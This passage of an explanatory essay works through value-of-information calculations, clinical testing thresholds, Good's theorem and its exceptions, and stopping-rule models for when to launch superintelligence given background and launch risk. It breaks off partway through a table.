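The group in the earlier examples gains 90 if its plan is sound and loses 10 if it isn't, so it should act only if its success probability is above 10%. At 8%, it should do nothing if it has to choose now. But it could first pay outside experts to look for flaws, or try the plan on a small scale. The most it should pay is the value of information, which is the rise in expected value from learning more before choosing.

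### What a perfect answer is worth

Suppose an investigation would show for certain whether the plan is sound. If the success probability is 8%, there is an 8% chance that the group will find the plan sound, carry it out and gain 90. Otherwise it will do nothing and gain zero. The average gain is therefore 7.2. Without the investigation, the group would do nothing and gain zero, so the investigation is worth 7.2.

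At 12%, the group would go ahead without investigating and gain 2 on average. A perfect answer would raise this to 10.8, so the answer is worth 8.8. In general,

$$\text{value of perfect information} = \min\big(pG,\ (1-p)L\big)$$

Below the action threshold, a perfect answer is worth $pG$, because it may show that a plan the group would have rejected is sound. Above the threshold, it is worth $(1-p)L$, because it may show that a plan the group would have tried is unsound. The answer is worth the most at the threshold, where both expressions equal 9 in this case.

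The value of the information depends on the absolute size of the stakes, although the action threshold didn't. Multiplying $G$ and $L$ by a million makes the information a million times more valuable. But if only $G$ grows, the information soon stops gaining value. Suppose success would gain 99,990 units and failure would waste 10 units of effort. With an 8% chance of success, the group should spend at most 9.2 units to find out whether the plan is sound, because the information can only spare it a 92% chance of wasting 10 units.

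Investigation is worth a great deal for a plan that might destroy what it is meant to save, but little for a long shot that can fail harmlessly. The second section considered a plan with a 10% chance of ending everything if it was unsound. When humanity's chance of surviving without the plan was 80%, the threshold for going ahead was 29% confidence that it was sound. A group that is 40% confident should therefore go ahead if it has to decide at once, but knowing for certain whether the plan is sound would be worth 4.8% of the entire value of humanity's future.

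Investigation can often reveal only how likely a plan is to work, not whether it will. The previous section described a group that thought its chance was equally likely to be 2% or 18%, depending on a fact it couldn't discover in time. If it could, it would do nothing at 2% and act at 18%, where it would gain 8 on average. Learning the fact is therefore worth 4. Knowing whether the plan will work is worth more, 9, because even a plan with an 18% chance usually fails.

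If the two possible chances were 9% and 11%, the average would still be 10%, but learning which was right would be worth only 0.5. Learning whether the chance is 14% or 30% would be worth nothing, because the group would act either way.

### A test that is sometimes wrong

Most tests make mistakes. Suppose that 80% of sound plans pass a certain test, and so do 20% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 plans with an 8% chance of being sound, 80 are sound and 64 of those pass. Of the 920 unsound plans, 184 pass. A plan that passes therefore has a 26% chance of being sound (64 out of 248), and one that fails has a 2% chance (16 out of 752). The group should act after a pass and do nothing after a fail. Its expected value is

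$$0.064 \times 90 - 0.184 \times 10 = 3.92$$

compared with zero if it doesn't test. The test is worth a little over half as much as a perfect answer.

If the success probability is 50%, the same test is worth nothing, because the group would go ahead with the plan whatever the result. A pass raises the probability to 80%, and a fail lowers it to 20%, which is still above the 10% threshold.

| Success probability | Choice without information | Value of a perfect answer | Value of the test |
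|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Do nothing | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5% | Do nothing | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 8% | Do nothing | 7.2 | 3.92 |
| 10% | Either | 9 | 5.4 |
| 12% | Act | 8.8 | 4.88 |
| 20% | Act | 8 | 2.8 |
| 50% | Act | 5 | 0 |

Doctors face the same question when they decide whether to order a diagnostic test. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace the calculation to Charles Peirce, who in 1884 worked out the average profit from predicting tornadoes. Peirce considered only places where tornadoes were so unlikely that people would take no precautions without a forecast. Böttcher and Felder add the opposite case, in which a doctor would treat the patient without a test. Their formula assumes that the decider always follows the result, so it gives the test a value of −5 at 50%. For someone who can ignore a failed test, the value is zero. An organisation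 whose rules oblige it to abandon any plan that fails the test would lose the 5.

These figures also assume that the group knows how often the test is wrong. Doctors can measure a test's error rate on earlier patients, but nobody has a set of earlier plans for averting extinction that are already known to be sound or unsound. If 60% of unsound plans pass rather than 20%, a pass raises the success probability only from 8% to 10.4%, and the value of the test drops from 3.92 to 0.24. Friendly reviewers who approve most of what they read could easily be that lenient.

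### The two testing thresholds

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test, and treat only if the result is positive.

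The group can find its own thresholds by comparing its three options. If the test costs $c$, the expected value of testing and then acting only after a pass is

$$0.8 \times 90\,p - 0.2 \times 10\,(1-p) - c = 74p - 2 - c$$

Doing nothing is worth zero, and acting without a test is worth $100p - 10$. Testing is better than doing nothing if $74p - 2 - c$ is above zero, and better than acting untested if it is above $100p - 10$. Solving each for $p$ gives

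$$\frac{2+c}{74} < p < \frac{8-c}{26}$$

A free test therefore helps between 2.7% and 30.8%. A test that costs 2 pays for itself only between 5.4% and 23.1%. With $a$ for the share of sound plans that pass and $f$ for the share of unsound ones, the general formula is

$$\frac{fL+c}{fL+aG} < p < \frac{(1-f)L-c}{(1-f)L+(1-a)G}$$

Kohn (2009) reaches the same result in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* by comparing the expected loss from each option. The loss from testing includes the price of the test, any harm it does and any loss from delay.

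As the test becomes more expensive, the range of probabilities at which it is worth buying narrows around the action threshold and then vanishes. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a paper about rural Burkina Faso, calls the cost at which the range vanishes the maximal test cost. For the group, this is 5.4, the test's value when the probability of success is 10%. If the test costs more than that, the group should act without testing if its probability of success is above 10% and do nothing if it is below.

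The malaria figures also show that when the threshold for acting is low, a test must be very accurate to change the decision. If only deaths count, doctors should treat a child whose chance of having malaria is above 0.3%, because the disease is so much more dangerous than the drugs. A negative test then changes the treatment only if it brings the child's chance below 0.3%. For adults the threshold is 7.1%, and it rises to 52.5% when the calculation includes costs and puts a high value on each death averted. Like the child's doctor, a group that faces an otherwise certain catastrophe and has a harmless plan would need overwhelming evidence against the plan to justify giving it up.

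Treating a test as only pass or fail makes testing look less useful than it often is. Real tests can also produce a score, and Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that ignoring the score biases the thresholds towards too little testing. Suppose the test separates clear failures from narrow ones, and 2% of sound plans and 40% of unsound plans fail clearly. A plan that started with a 50% chance of being sound then has less than a 5% chance after a clear failure, so the group should drop it. For a plan that starts at 50%, the test is now worth 1.1 rather than nothing.

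### Which doubt to resolve first

If every stage of a plan must succeed, the group can stop as soon as one fails, so the order of the stages affects how much it should expect to spend. Suppose a safeguard must pass both a laboratory trial and a legal review. The trial costs 4 and the safeguard has a 20% chance of passing it, while the review costs 1 and the safeguard has a 90% chance of passing. If the trial comes first, the group pays 4 and then has a 20% chance of paying another 1, for an expected cost of 4.2. If the review comes first, it pays 1 and then has a 90% chance of paying another 4, for an expected cost of 4.6. The trial should come first, even though it costs more, because the safeguard will probably fail it and the group then won't need to pay for the review.

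For two tests with costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ and chances of passing $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first should come before the second if

$$c_1 + p_1c_2 < c_2 + p_2c_1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{c_1}{1-p_1} < \frac{c_2}{1-p_2}$$

The group should run tests in ascending order of cost divided by the chance of failing, which puts the trial (4/0.8 = 5) before the review (1/0.1 = 10). The rule extends to any number of independent tests, because swapping any two adjacent tests that are in the wrong order lowers the expected cost.

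The order can determine whether a long shot is worth trying at all. Suppose that a plan costs 10 in total, would be worth 100 if it worked, and has an 8% chance of working. Someone who pays the whole 10 at the start loses 2 on average. But suppose that the work consists of a stage costing 1 with a 20% chance of success and a stage costing 9 with a 40% chance, and that they can come in either order. If the group starts with the cheap stage and continues only if it succeeds, the expected value is

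$$-1 + 0.2 \times (-9 + 0.4 \times 100) = 5.2$$

If the plan starts with the expensive stage, its expected value is −1.4, so it isn't worth starting. The chance of success is 8% in every case.

The rule assumes that the group completes a stage before learning whether it has failed. In research, an idea often fails partway through. In Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, a task is equally likely to fail at any moment, and it is best to do the tasks with the highest failure rate first. A task that takes time $T$ and has a chance $p$ of success has a failure rate of $\ln(1/p)/T$.

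The two rules can disagree. Suppose one task takes ten days and has a 10% chance of success, while another takes one day and has an 85% chance. If failures appear only at the end of a task, the short task should come first, because the expected total is then 9.5 days rather than 10.1. If failures can appear at any time, the long task takes only about four days on average before it fails or finishes, and doing it first lowers the expected total from 4.2 days to 4.0. A group that can arrange for a large, doubtful stage to fail early should start it sooner.

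The order of the tests doesn't change what the group knows after all of them are done. Böttcher and Felder make the same point about diagnosis, where the order affects only the expected cost and harm of testing. Their formulas assume that the results of different tests are independent, given whether the patient is ill, but they warn that in practice the results may be correlated. The simple ratio may likewise give the wrong order if a plan's stages depend on the same people or the same theory.

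When one success is enough, as with several designs for the same safeguard, the group should start with the design that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of success and stop at the first one that works.

### Good's theorem

In the table above, the value of the test falls to zero but never below it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never lowers it by looking at free evidence before she chooses, and that she raises it if some possible result would lead her to a better choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had the idea earlier in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson published a version of the argument in 1931.

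The proof is short. Suppose that without the evidence she would choose action A. After any result she can still choose A, so the best action given that result is at least as good as A. Since this is true of every result, it is true of their average. If $e$ stands for a possible result and $a$ for an action,

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EV(a \mid e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EV(a \mid e) \;=\; \max_a EV(a)$$

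The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. A government that can set a different tax regime for each American state will do at least as well as one that must choose a single regime, because it can give every state the same one.

The theorem has several conditions. Gathering the evidence must not use up money, time or anything else of value, or close off other opportunities. Looking at it must not affect how well any action would turn out. The decider must be certain that she will revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. She must also know exactly which result she has received. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the proof to evidence that leaves her somewhat uncertain about what she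 has learned, as long as she revises her probabilities by a standard rule for such cases.

The theorem holds on average, so free evidence can still mislead. If the plan has an 8% chance of being sound, the group has an 18.4% chance of testing an unsound plan, seeing it pass and losing 10 that it would otherwise have kept. It should accept this risk because the 6.4% chance of gaining 90 outweighs it.

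### When looking changes the outcome

Some exceptions arise because getting the information changes the options. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. If she reads a plot summary first, the novel loses its appeal and she picks the biography, which she will enjoy less than she would have enjoyed the novel. In a more mechanical case from Pruss (2026), someone tests a car by starting it, which uses gasoline and can make a later bet on the car worse by more than the information is worth.

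Other people's reactions can have the same effect. Suppose the group's plan passes the test and other groups respond by abandoning precautions worth 20. At 8%, the chance of a pass is 24.8%, so the expected loss is 4.96, more than the 3.92 that the test is worth. The group should then test in secret or not test at all. Information from a test can also be misused. Testing a defence against an engineered pandemic might require someone to make the germ or work out how to make it. If that carries a 5% chance of misuse that does 100 units of harm, the expected loss is 5, which again exceeds the value of the test.

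The usual reply, which Wheeler describes as Bayesian lore, is that such cases aren't exceptions, because the information only seemed free. Once we include its hidden downsides, the decider faces an ordinary trade-off. This is convincing for the germ and the abandoned precautions, but it means that a group can't treat a test as free just because it costs no money.

One of Schwarz's examples is harder to explain in this way. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she expected you not to. You think the two are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you will conclude that she foresaw it and take the black box. But looking can't move the money, so by your current odds the black box is worth only 50 cents on average, and you do better not to look.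 This reasoning depends on causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects. Philosophers dispute whether that is the right theory for choices that someone has predicted.

Ahmed and Salow challenge the condition that the decider can tell which result she has received. In their example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the direction down to three neighbouring positions, with the true one in the middle. If the hand points at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and you lose because 53 is odd. If the true number is even, you bet on odd and also lose, so you would do better not to look.

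Ahmed and Salow dispute the obvious objection that the middle position should seem the most likely, in which case looking would help. They argue that if Good's theorem depends on how inexact perception works, it is not a platitude. The example is contrived, but people face a version of the problem when they read an ambiguous test result and are unsure what they have seen.

### Deciders who don't maximise expected value

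The remaining exceptions concern people who follow a different rule for choosing, and involve no hidden cost. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory in which a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The person starts with the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function is the probability itself, the result is ordinary expected utility. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) mainly uses the square of the probability, which gives uncertain improvements less weight.

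The theory can explain a common pattern of choices that violates expected utility theory. Many people prefer $1,000 for certain to a lottery with 100 tickets, of which ten pay $2,000, 89 pay $1,000 and one pays nothing. With squared probabilities, the lottery scores 990, less than the 1,000 for the certain option. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. The second choice is the same as the first, except that $1,000 has been removed from the same 89 tickets in both options, so under expected utility theory the preference shouldn't change.

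Suppose someone with these preferences can find out, before the first choice, whether her ticket is one of the 11 on which the two options differ. If it is, she will switch to the lottery, because it offers a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,000. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 whatever she chooses. Finding out is therefore equivalent to choosing the lottery, which she currently considers worse than the sure thing, so she would rather not find out.

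The same thing can happen with the group's plan. At a success probability of 50%, acting without a test scores

$$-10 + 0.5^2 \times 100 = 15$$

If a person with squared weights takes the free test and it comes back as a fail, the success probability will be 20%. The plan will then score −6, and she will abandon it. Testing first therefore gives her a 40% chance of gaining 90, a 50% chance of getting nothing and a 10% chance of losing 10, which scores

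$$-10 + 0.9^2 \times 10 + 0.4^2 \times 90 = 12.5$$

So the cautious person refuses the test, because she knows she won't ignore a fail. Someone who maximises expected value would ignore it, and would therefore find the test useless at 50% but harmless.

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) explains such refusals by the risk that evidence will mislead someone into a worse action than she would otherwise have taken. In expected utility theory, the possible benefit of relevant free evidence always outweighs this risk, but it may not for a person who prefers safe options. Buchak suggested that a person could have a duty as an inquirer to look at evidence even when doing so is bad for her other goals. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this duty fails too if this kind of risk-avoidance is rational. They leave open whether to accept that conclusion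 or give up the risk-avoidance.

A person who could commit to ignoring a failing result would have no reason to refuse the test, and Campbell-Moore and Salow note that people who stick to their earlier plans can still follow the rule of always looking at the evidence. For a group deciding on humanity's behalf, making such a commitment seems better than staying ignorant. The group could write down in advance which results would change its choice, and by how much.

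The cautious rule from the previous section, which judges each option by its lowest expected value, has a similar problem. Suppose the plan has a firm 50% chance of being sound, so that acting is worth 40. The group has also heard an unrelated rumour, and can say only that the probability of it being true is between 2% and 18%. A colleague knows the truth about both and offers to reveal whether they match, meaning that either the plan is sound and the rumour is true, or the plan is unsound and the rumour is false.

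If they match, the plan is as likely to be sound as the rumour was to be true. The group's firm 50% becomes a range from 2% to 18%, and under the cautious rule it gives up the plan. If they don't match, the range is 82% to 98% and the group acts. Each answer has a 50% chance, so in the worst case listening to the colleague is worth half of 72, or 36. That is less than 40, so the group refuses to listen. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows more generally that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing rules for choosing with them. A defender of single probabilities can count this against those rules, while someone who thinks the evidence justifies only a range has to accept that free information will sometimes seem worth avoiding.

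### Should one favour options with less evidence?

Askell (2017) argues in *The Moral Value of Information* that the amount of evidence behind a plan matters, but that it often counts in favour of the more speculative option. Many people think instead that a well-tested plan is better than a speculative one with the same expected value. Askell quotes the charity evaluator GiveWell, which objects to expected value calculations that ignore how well-tested each option is. Suppose you can certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but wildly guess that $1,000 spent on medical research would save two lives. Such a calculation seems to favour the research.

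Askell compares a coin that nobody has tested with one that has landed heads in about half of a million flips. The chance of heads on the next flip is 50% for both, but five heads in a row would change your estimate considerably for the untested coin and hardly at all for the other. She calls the second estimate more resilient. New evidence can change a less resilient estimate a lot, so there is more to gain from seeking that evidence before making further choices.

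Her main example involves two diseases that doctors can't tell apart. Two well-studied drugs each cure one of the diseases, and either adds five years to a patient's life on average. A new drug works on both, but after only one trial it is equally likely to add two years or ten. Its average is six, so a doctor who must choose now should prescribe it. A full trial would cost $5,000. If it showed that the new drug adds only two years, the doctor would go back to an old drug, which would give each patient three more years. There is a 50% chance of this, so the trial is worth 1.5 years for each future patient. A trial of the old drugs would be worth almost nothing.

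Askell says the trial is the better use of money if there are more than 2,000 patients, but by her own figures the threshold is 200. Each treatment costs $100, so $5,000 would buy the new drug for 50 people and add 300 years of life. At 1.5 years per patient, the trial would add the same 300 years with 200 patients.

Exploring is therefore most worthwhile when many later decisions depend on the answer. Suppose a foundation can fund the same kind of project repeatedly, with the usual gain of 90 or loss of 10 each time. If the chance of success is known to be 10%, the first attempt is worth zero and the foundation learns nothing useful from it. If the chance is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, the first attempt is still worth zero in itself, but a success would raise the estimated chance for the next attempt to 16.4%, making each further attempt worth 6.4. With 20 more attempts available and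 a 10% chance that the first succeeds, the information from the first attempt is worth at least 12.8.

A plan to avert extinction may get only one full attempt, so learning afterwards that it was a bad plan would be too late to help. Useful experiments have to come before the attempt, as small trials or as work on one plan that reveals something about others. Askell also accepts that exploration makes sense only if it uses few resources and delay does little harm. She mentions that someone very worried about climate change or nuclear war might think it better to act on those directly.

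Askell's argument also doesn't support taking speculative estimates at face value. The optimizer's curse, described in the previous section, affects poorly evidenced options the most because their estimates contain the largest errors. In her example, the new drug's single trial suggested a benefit of more than six years, but she lowered the estimate to six because most new drugs do little. It makes sense to add the value of information only after such a correction. If the correction lowers a speculative plan's estimated chance of success from 20% to 8%, the plan may still be worth testing, but a group that skips the correction would carry it out untested.

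### What is research on existential risk worth?

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), tried to estimate the value of this kind of research in "How much it matters to know what matters", a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The New Atlantis (2009), which live-blogged the event, reports that she put the risk from AI at 7% and the number of lives affected at about seven billion, and used these figures to calculate a value in dollars. She concluded that people should think very hard about the risks and benefits, and should fund AI research and her own institute. The blogger found the calculation silly. Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* was much friendlier, although its writer disclosed a fondness for the general approach, which treats how long to think as a decision with its own benefits and drawbacks.

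Multiplying Salamon's two inputs gives an expected loss of 490 million lives. The value of research also depends on how likely it is to change what people do and how much difference that change would make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research programme has a 1% chance of redirecting other people's efforts, and that redirecting them would lower the risk by an extra 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save seven million lives on average, so the research would save an expected 70,000 lives, worth $700 billion at the $10 million per life that Jones uses.

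If both invented numbers are a hundred times too high, the research is worth seven lives, or $70 million. That could still justify a small research team, but not a programme costing billions. The chance of changing anyone's decision is especially easy to overestimate, given how little the debates in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament changed participants' views.

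## When does waiting for evidence cost more than it gains?

Waiting for evidence has a downside even when the evidence is free. The heart patient from the second section may have a safer operation if he waits a year for a better surgeon and more tests, but the disease could kill him first. The same problem arises for any plan that gets safer with preparation while the danger it addresses continues.

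Background risk accumulates while one waits, and launch risk is taken once, when one acts. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls them state risk and step risk, terms from an earlier book by Bostrom. The chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth is a background risk because it grows with every year that humanity stays unprotected. Creating the first superintelligence is a launch risk. If it goes well, the system could protect humanity from asteroids and much else, so each year of delay prolongs the background risk.

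### The stopping rule

In the simplest model, a catastrophe strikes with constant probability $h$ per year until the launch. The launch fails with probability $x$, which starts at $x_0$ and shrinks at a rate $s$ as safety work continues. A failed launch is fatal, and a successful one ends all further risk. The chance of surviving both the wait and a launch at time $t$ is

$$P(t) = e^{-ht}\,(1-x), \qquad x = x_0e^{-st}$$

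and its rate of change is

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = e^{-ht}\,\big[\,sx - h(1-x)\,\big]$$

The term $sx$ is the launch risk that a little more waiting removes. The term $h(1-x)$ is the chance that a catastrophe strikes in the meantime and destroys a future that the launch would have secured. Waiting helps as long as the first term is larger, so one should launch when

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{h}{s}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{h}{h+s}$$

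Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the launch risk, initially 20%, shrinks by 10% a year. Under the rule, the launch should happen once the risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes about 30 years. The first year of waiting removes 1.9 percentage points of launch risk and adds less than 0.1 points of background risk. By the thirtieth year, the yearly reduction in launch risk and the added background risk are both about 0.1 points. Waiting the full 30 years raises the chance of survival from 80% to 96%.

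Binder published a minimalist model of this kind in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is the same rule as the equation above. The chance of a successful launch, $1-x$, grows by $sx$ a year, so its proportional growth rate is $sx/(1-x)$, and setting that equal to $h$ gives the equation.

| Background hazard per year | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from a 20% start | Chance of survival |
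|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 79 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 9 years | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | None | 80% |

The exact launch date makes little difference. With a hazard of 0.1% and progress of 10%, launching after 20 years gives a 95% chance of survival and launching after 40 gives 96%, almost the same as the best date. Misjudging the hazard is more serious. If people wait 30 years because they believe the hazard is 0.1% when it is really 1%, their chance of survival is 73%, which is worse than if they had launched immediately. If they make the opposite mistake and wait only eight years, their chance is 90% instead of 96%.

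Under this model, if safety never improves, launching immediately is the best choice even if the launch has a 99% chance of killing everyone. This is because the model assumes a constant background hazard, which makes extinction eventually certain if nobody launches. The second section assumed instead that humanity had some chance of surviving without the plan, so a launch would have to offer a better one. The truth may lie in between, since people could reduce the background hazard by other means, such as better defences against pandemics. The faster they can do that, the longer it makes sense to wait.

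Someone who also fears disasters short of human extinction will accept a higher launch risk. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of its own destruction in a nuclear war would launch at a 9% risk, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1%. If someone published a safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch at once. In this model it would otherwise have launched about three years later, at 9%, so publishing the technique does harm only if people would have used those years to stop the launch or to make the system much safer.

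### How large is the background risk?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* takes its numbers from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined, and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. These add up to no more than about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year. If that were the whole background risk, and safety improved by 10% a year, the rule would give a wait of about 65 years from a starting risk of 20%.

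The 0.1% used above is about thirty times higher, and matches the yearly chance of extinction that Stern assumed in his review of climate economics. Whether it is reasonable depends on dangers that don't exist yet. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* presents other new technologies, particularly synthetic biology, as the strongest argument for hurrying, because they might one day let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. If such a technology is coming on a known date, a constant hazard is a poor model, because waiting adds little risk until shortly before that date, when the added risk rises sharply.

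The paper also roughly guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50% risk, and that each year of safety research removes one percentage point. In the model above, each year instead removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. At one point a year, with a background hazard of 0.1%, each year of waiting removes at least ten times as much risk as it adds, so waiting is worthwhile for the full 50 years, until no risk from superintelligence is left. With a fixed share of 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile after 39 years, when the remaining risk is 1%. The paper calls its figures very uncertain but argues that they need only be right to within a factor of ten. That accuracy is enough to conclude that some delay is worthwhile if ordinary background risks are as small as Ord believes, but not to determine how long the delay should be.

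### If only living people count

Bostrom's simplest model, which put the break-even launch risk for living people at about 97%, compared launching superintelligence now with never launching it. His timing models allow people to wait while safety improves. The background hazard is now everyone's ordinary chance of dying, which he sets at 1 in 40 a year to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. After a successful launch it falls to 1 in 1,400. Writing these rates as $m_0$ and $m_1$, and the rate of safety progress as $r$, he finds that the best time to launch is

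$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{x_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. This amounts to waiting until the risk falls to $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$. Since $m_1$ is tiny, that is nearly the stopping rule above with a hazard of 2.5% a year. These are some of the delays that Bostrom reports:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
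| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | 58 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch. If a starting risk of 80% falls by only 0.1% a year, waiting a year removes less than a tenth of a percentage point. Meanwhile, 2.5% of people die, and each loses a 20% chance of a very long life, which is equivalent to adding half a percentage point of risk. Waiting therefore does more harm than good, even at a risk of 80%. If the risk falls by 90% a year, waiting is extremely valuable at first, but after two years the risk is about 1% and there is little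 left to remove. The longest waits are justified at intermediate rates of progress, where each year helps but the work takes decades.

Bostrom then adds the adjustments that the second section applied to his simplest model: a discount rate, a life that is twice as good after the launch, and risk aversion, meaning that extra years count for less in a very long life. With the launch risk falling by 10% a year, the best delays are:

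| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the best delay because the potential gains lie mostly in the distant future, while the years people could lose are near. The effect is much larger when progress is slow. If risk starts at 80% and falls 1% a year, a 3% discount rate extends the best delay from 14 years to 76.

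Discounting can also shorten the best delay if life after the launch is twice as good, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7. Without the improvement, the same change lengthens it from 10.4 years to 12.5.

However good life after the launch might be, waiting is better if the risk is too high. With a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, the highest risk at which an immediate launch is best approaches 34% as the value of that life grows without limit. Above that level it is better to wait, because the more valuable that life is, the more important it is to reach it safely.

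Risk aversion makes less difference than one might expect. If safety improves by 10% a year and the starting risk is 50% or more, the best choice in the model for a risk-averse person is to launch when the risk falls to about 21%. If safety improves by 1% a year and the starting risk is 80%, the best choice is to wait 32 years and launch at a risk of 58%. These figures depend on the assumption, criticised in the second section, that nobody cares whether there are future generations.

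### Waiting at the right stage

The pace of safety research probably varies. Bostrom expects it to speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it directly, and to slow down when they have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, the system is available now, and the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

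With a starting risk of 5%, the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months. It is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when progress enters a slower stage. This is because, under the stopping rule, slower progress raises the level of risk at which one should launch. A risk that was worth reducing further when progress was 25% a year may no longer be worth reducing when progress is 5% a year.

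The scenario also implies that a year of waiting is worth more after the system exists than before. If the system is five years away and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until the system is built, the model's best option is to build it immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends entirely on his assumption that safety would improve in a burst once a superintelligence was available to study. Nobody has measured how fast that improvement would be, and if the burst never came, people who had hurried would have given up years of useful preparation.

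The best length of pause also depends on the ordinary death rate. With a starting risk of 80%, it would grow from 6.3 years to 18 if medicine cut the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch. It would shrink to 2.6 years if near-superintelligent systems made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate.

### If future generations count

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is about what is lost by delaying advanced technology if possible future people matter as much as living ones. Such technology could support an enormous number of happy lives in space, so every year without it wastes enormous potential. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that utilitarians should maximise the probability that humanity eventually reaches that stage, rather than the speed at which it does.

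Suppose that humanity's future could last a billion years, and that each year of delay loses one year of it, or a billionth of the total. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the total, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose.

This assumes that waiting is otherwise safe. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, each year of delay also reduces the expected value of the future by up to a thousandth, a million times more than the lost time does. For someone who gives future generations full weight, almost all the expected loss from waiting therefore comes from the chance that a catastrophe strikes first. The simplest model in this section measures that loss, so its stopping rule is the right one for them. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they should wait about 30 years, while someone who counts only the life expectancy of people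 alive today should wait eight months.

The two Bostrom papers thus differ mostly in what they include in $h$. For living people, it includes heart disease, cancer and old age, but for humanity as a whole it includes only the chance of an existential catastrophe, because deaths from those other causes, though terrible, don't threaten humanity's future.

### Waiting for test results

The analysis so far assumes that waiting makes the launch safer but reveals nothing about how dangerous it is. Bostrom's safety-testing model combines this safety gain with the value of testing, which the previous section measured by whether a test's result could change the decision.

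When the system first exists, nobody knows its launch risk. It could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the decider considers all seven equally likely, so the average is 50%. Safety work then lowers the risk in stages, as in the scenario above. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The decider updates her beliefs after each result and either launches or keeps waiting.

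At the first test, all seven possible risks are a fifth lower than at the start. Her beliefs then change as follows:

| Initial risk | Risk at first test | Belief before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 14.3% | 23.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 16% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 64% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
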